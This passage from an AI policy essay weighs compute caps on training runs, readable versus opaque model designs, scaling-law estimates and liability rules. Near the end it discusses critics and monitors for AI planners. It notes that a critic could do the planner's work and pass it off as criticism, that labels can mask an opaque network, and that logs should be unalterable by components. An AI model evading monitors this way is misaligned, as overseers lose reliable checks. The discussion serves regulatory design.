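The estimate has held up only in part. A single H100 chip now does about as many operations a second as the whole $150,000 machine. But people increasingly get translation from general models, and learning many skills at once takes far more compute than using one of those skills. Drexler's machine would need more than 300 years for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. He partly allowed for this, since he expected training for broad tasks to need more hardware. He also thought developers could often avoid one huge run by training narrower components in parallel, with little communication between them.

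FlexOlmo is a later example of that approach. Developers train its experts separately on different data, then merge them. Under a limit on compute per training run, several organisations could each stay within the limit and still produce a larger model together. Regulators would have to decide whether the merged model counts as one run or several. If it counts as several, the limit encourages developers to combine separately trained parts, but it also permits a large general model whose inner workings nobody can read.

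Narrow systems can still take very little compute to train. By one estimate, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4. But the same may not hold for other tasks that sound narrow. Self-driving cars, for example, need broad knowledge to drive safely.

General models don't need a giant training run either. By the figures in Steerling's comparison table, LLaMA3 8B took about $1.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, well under a cap of $10^{25}$. To make general models unattractive, a cap would therefore have to be much lower than the ones under discussion. Even a cap that pushed developers towards narrow systems wouldn't necessarily make those systems readable. People can't read AlphaFold's computation, for example, although AlphaFold is a narrow system.

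### A readable design under the cap

Suppose a government sets a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP on each training run. The compute for an ordinary language model is approximately

$$C=6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. A widely used rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $D=20N$ gives $C=120N^2$, so

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}$$

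At the cap, this gives a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. If a readable design needs 100 times as much compute for the same quality, the lower end of the range OpenAI measured for its weight-sparse models, then at the cap it performs only as well as an ordinary model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, which would have about 29 billion parameters. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the equivalent ordinary model would have about 9 billion parameters.

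A tenfold difference in size sounds decisive, but scaling laws suggest a smaller difference in performance. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this formula for a language model's prediction error, or loss:

$$L(C)=1070\,C^{-0.155}+1.7$$

The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. At the cap, the ordinary model's loss is 0.14 above that floor and the readable model's is 0.29, so the readable model has about twice as much avoidable error. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues similarly calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that halving a model's error rate on a task takes about 90 times the training compute. If a long task consists of independent steps, doubling the error rate at each step roughly halves the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability.

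That might be acceptable for a model whose workings people can check. But this assumes that a design needing 100 times more compute in very small models would still need 100 times more at this scale, which nobody has tested.

The formula also suggests that tighter caps would put readable designs at a greater disadvantage. The gap between the two models' losses would be 0.07 under a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP and 0.15 under a cap of $10^{25}$. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, a design that uses compute less efficiently falls further behind when compute is scarce.

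A cap on single training runs could still help by leaving rich companies with money for kinds of readability that need labour rather than training compute. A company could pay doctors to label concepts, researchers to trace circuits or engineers to test the boundaries between components. This would help methods like concept bottlenecks and probes, but not weight-sparse networks. Christiano's case for agents built from readable steps also applies under a cap, because such agents can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. But the company could equally spend the money on better training data for an opaque model, and probably would if customers judged only the results.

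### Better algorithms help opaque models too

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress makes training 2.8 times more efficient each year, so effective compute doubles about every eight months. Progress could be faster, so a rate of 6 times a year is also worth trying.

If algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient each year, they make up for a 100-fold difference in compute in about four and a half years. At 6 times a year, it takes about two and a half. If a government allowed only the readable design, and that design benefited from the same discoveries, developers would need that long to reach the performance that opaque designs can reach today under the same compute cap. A government that thought the risks were serious might accept a delay of a few years in exchange for transparency.

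If both designs are legal, though, the opaque one improves at the same rate and stays ahead by the same factor of 100. The gap closes only if researchers reduce the extra compute that readability requires, and a cap doesn't direct their effort there. A company that can't train larger models has good reason to work on efficiency, but it will see results sooner by making its opaque models more efficient.

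Algorithmic progress also weakens the cap. To hold ordinary models at the performance that $10^{25}$ FLOP buys today, a government would have to lower the cap every year:

| Time | Cap if efficiency improves 2.8 times a year | Cap if it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 year | $3.6\times10^{24}$ | $1.7\times10^{24}$ |
| 3 years | $4.6\times10^{23}$ | $4.6\times10^{22}$ |
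| 5 years | $5.8\times10^{22}$ | $1.3\times10^{21}$ |

The last figure is close to Drexler's estimate for the 2017 translation system. One H100 at full speed could do such a run in about 15 days, so inspectors would have to watch individual chips rather than just a few large data centres.

These rates may not hold under a low cap. Fogelson and colleagues cite research which found that many algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones. If large runs are illegal, some of the measured progress won't be available to anyone who obeys the law. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow others down.

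### Small models that catch up

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, think compute limits have a more basic weakness. They compare two developers who each start with $1,000 to train a model. One multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, as leading companies have done, while the other always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better algorithms and from hardware that does 1.4 times as much per dollar each year.

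The richer developer's advantage in loss grows at first, then shrinks, because each extra FLOP improves a large model less than a small one. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years. With these growth rates, the published formula gives a little over three years under a newer scaling law and about ten under an older one, so the date is quite uncertain. Under the newer law, the richer developer is spending over 300,000 times as much by the tenth year, but its advantage has fallen to less than half of its peak.

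Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best models overall and the best in a fixed price range had narrowed considerably on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

Whether small models catch up also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues, from the same group, show that a fixed-budget model always catches up in the long run on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead or pull further away. Chess programs illustrate both cases. Bigger computers may keep making them stronger, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to do that gains nothing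 from a stronger one.

Many dangers resemble the second case. If a model is good enough to guide a novice through making a weapon, it matters little that a better one exists. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides on the same research, Thompson notes that small models with advanced abilities would give better tools to both poorer countries and cybercriminals. A law that required transparency only above $10^{25}$ FLOP would eventually miss opaque models with the same dangerous ability. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls delay a rival from gaining abilities of this kind but don't stop it permanently.

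Catching up is more favourable to readable designs. A readable model that needs 100 times as much compute is in a similar position to the developer with the small budget, and its disadvantage in loss shrinks as compute grows. Eventually, nobody may notice the difference on a bounded job such as matching invoices to orders, though customers who want the longest tasks done would still notice it.

Competition also makes small differences in performance matter. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best. A readable model that is 1% worse would lose such a contract every time. A buyer could solve this by making readability a condition for bidding, but better algorithms and cheaper chips don't.

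### Rules that would reward transparency

The 2025 proposal includes incentives as well as caps. Developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm, whether or not they had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that were trained with less than a tenth of the capped compute. Licensing requirements would also rise with risk, from none for the least risky systems to approval before training for the riskiest.

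This proposal would favour much of what Drexler wanted in 2019. A company could avoid the heaviest liability by selling a narrow service, or a general system that gives advice and takes no actions. But an opaque translator and a readable one would get the same treatment. A developer could also avoid the heaviest liability by proving that a system is safe and controllable. Readability might help with that proof, but the proposal doesn't reward it directly.

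Regulators would also have to judge the assembled system. Each of MADDIE's workers is narrow, while the Orchestrator and its loop pursue the goal. If a company could claim the easier terms for each component separately, it could build an autonomous general system without being subject to the stricter rules.

A law could directly offset the extra compute that readable models need by giving them a larger training allowance. In the worked example, the readable design would need $10^{27}$ FLOP to match an opaque model at the cap of $10^{25}$. A badly designed exemption would be dangerous, because a developer could attach convincing labels to a network that remains mostly opaque and then train it with 100 times the normal limit. Regulators would need a test that a model can't pass on its labels alone. They could let independent reviewers read the model, ask them to predict where it will fail,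 and then check the predictions on new cases. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they predicted that their model would miscount brackets in long lists. Regulators could then grant larger allowances to models whose failures reviewers predict more accurately.

Inference limits would need an exemption for checking. If a critic's tokens count the same as a planner's, the easiest way to meet the limit is to remove the critic. A separate allowance for critics and monitors would avoid this, provided that they had no tools for acting and couldn't do the planner's work and pass it back labelled as criticism. A law that adds up training compute would need a similar exemption for critics trained separately from the planner, or developers would still have a reason to use copies of one model instead. To qualify for either exemption, a developer could show that the critics catch different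 mistakes when they all review the same set of bad plans.

Because small models may catch up, some of these rules would have to apply to uses instead of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues suggest looking beyond compute to data, algorithms and new research. A bank regulator, for example, could require any system that approves payments to record every message between its components in a log that the components can't alter. The rule would apply whether a model was trained on one chip or 100,000. It would make transparency a condition of doing business in banking, but it wouldn't constrain a criminal running an opaque model at home.
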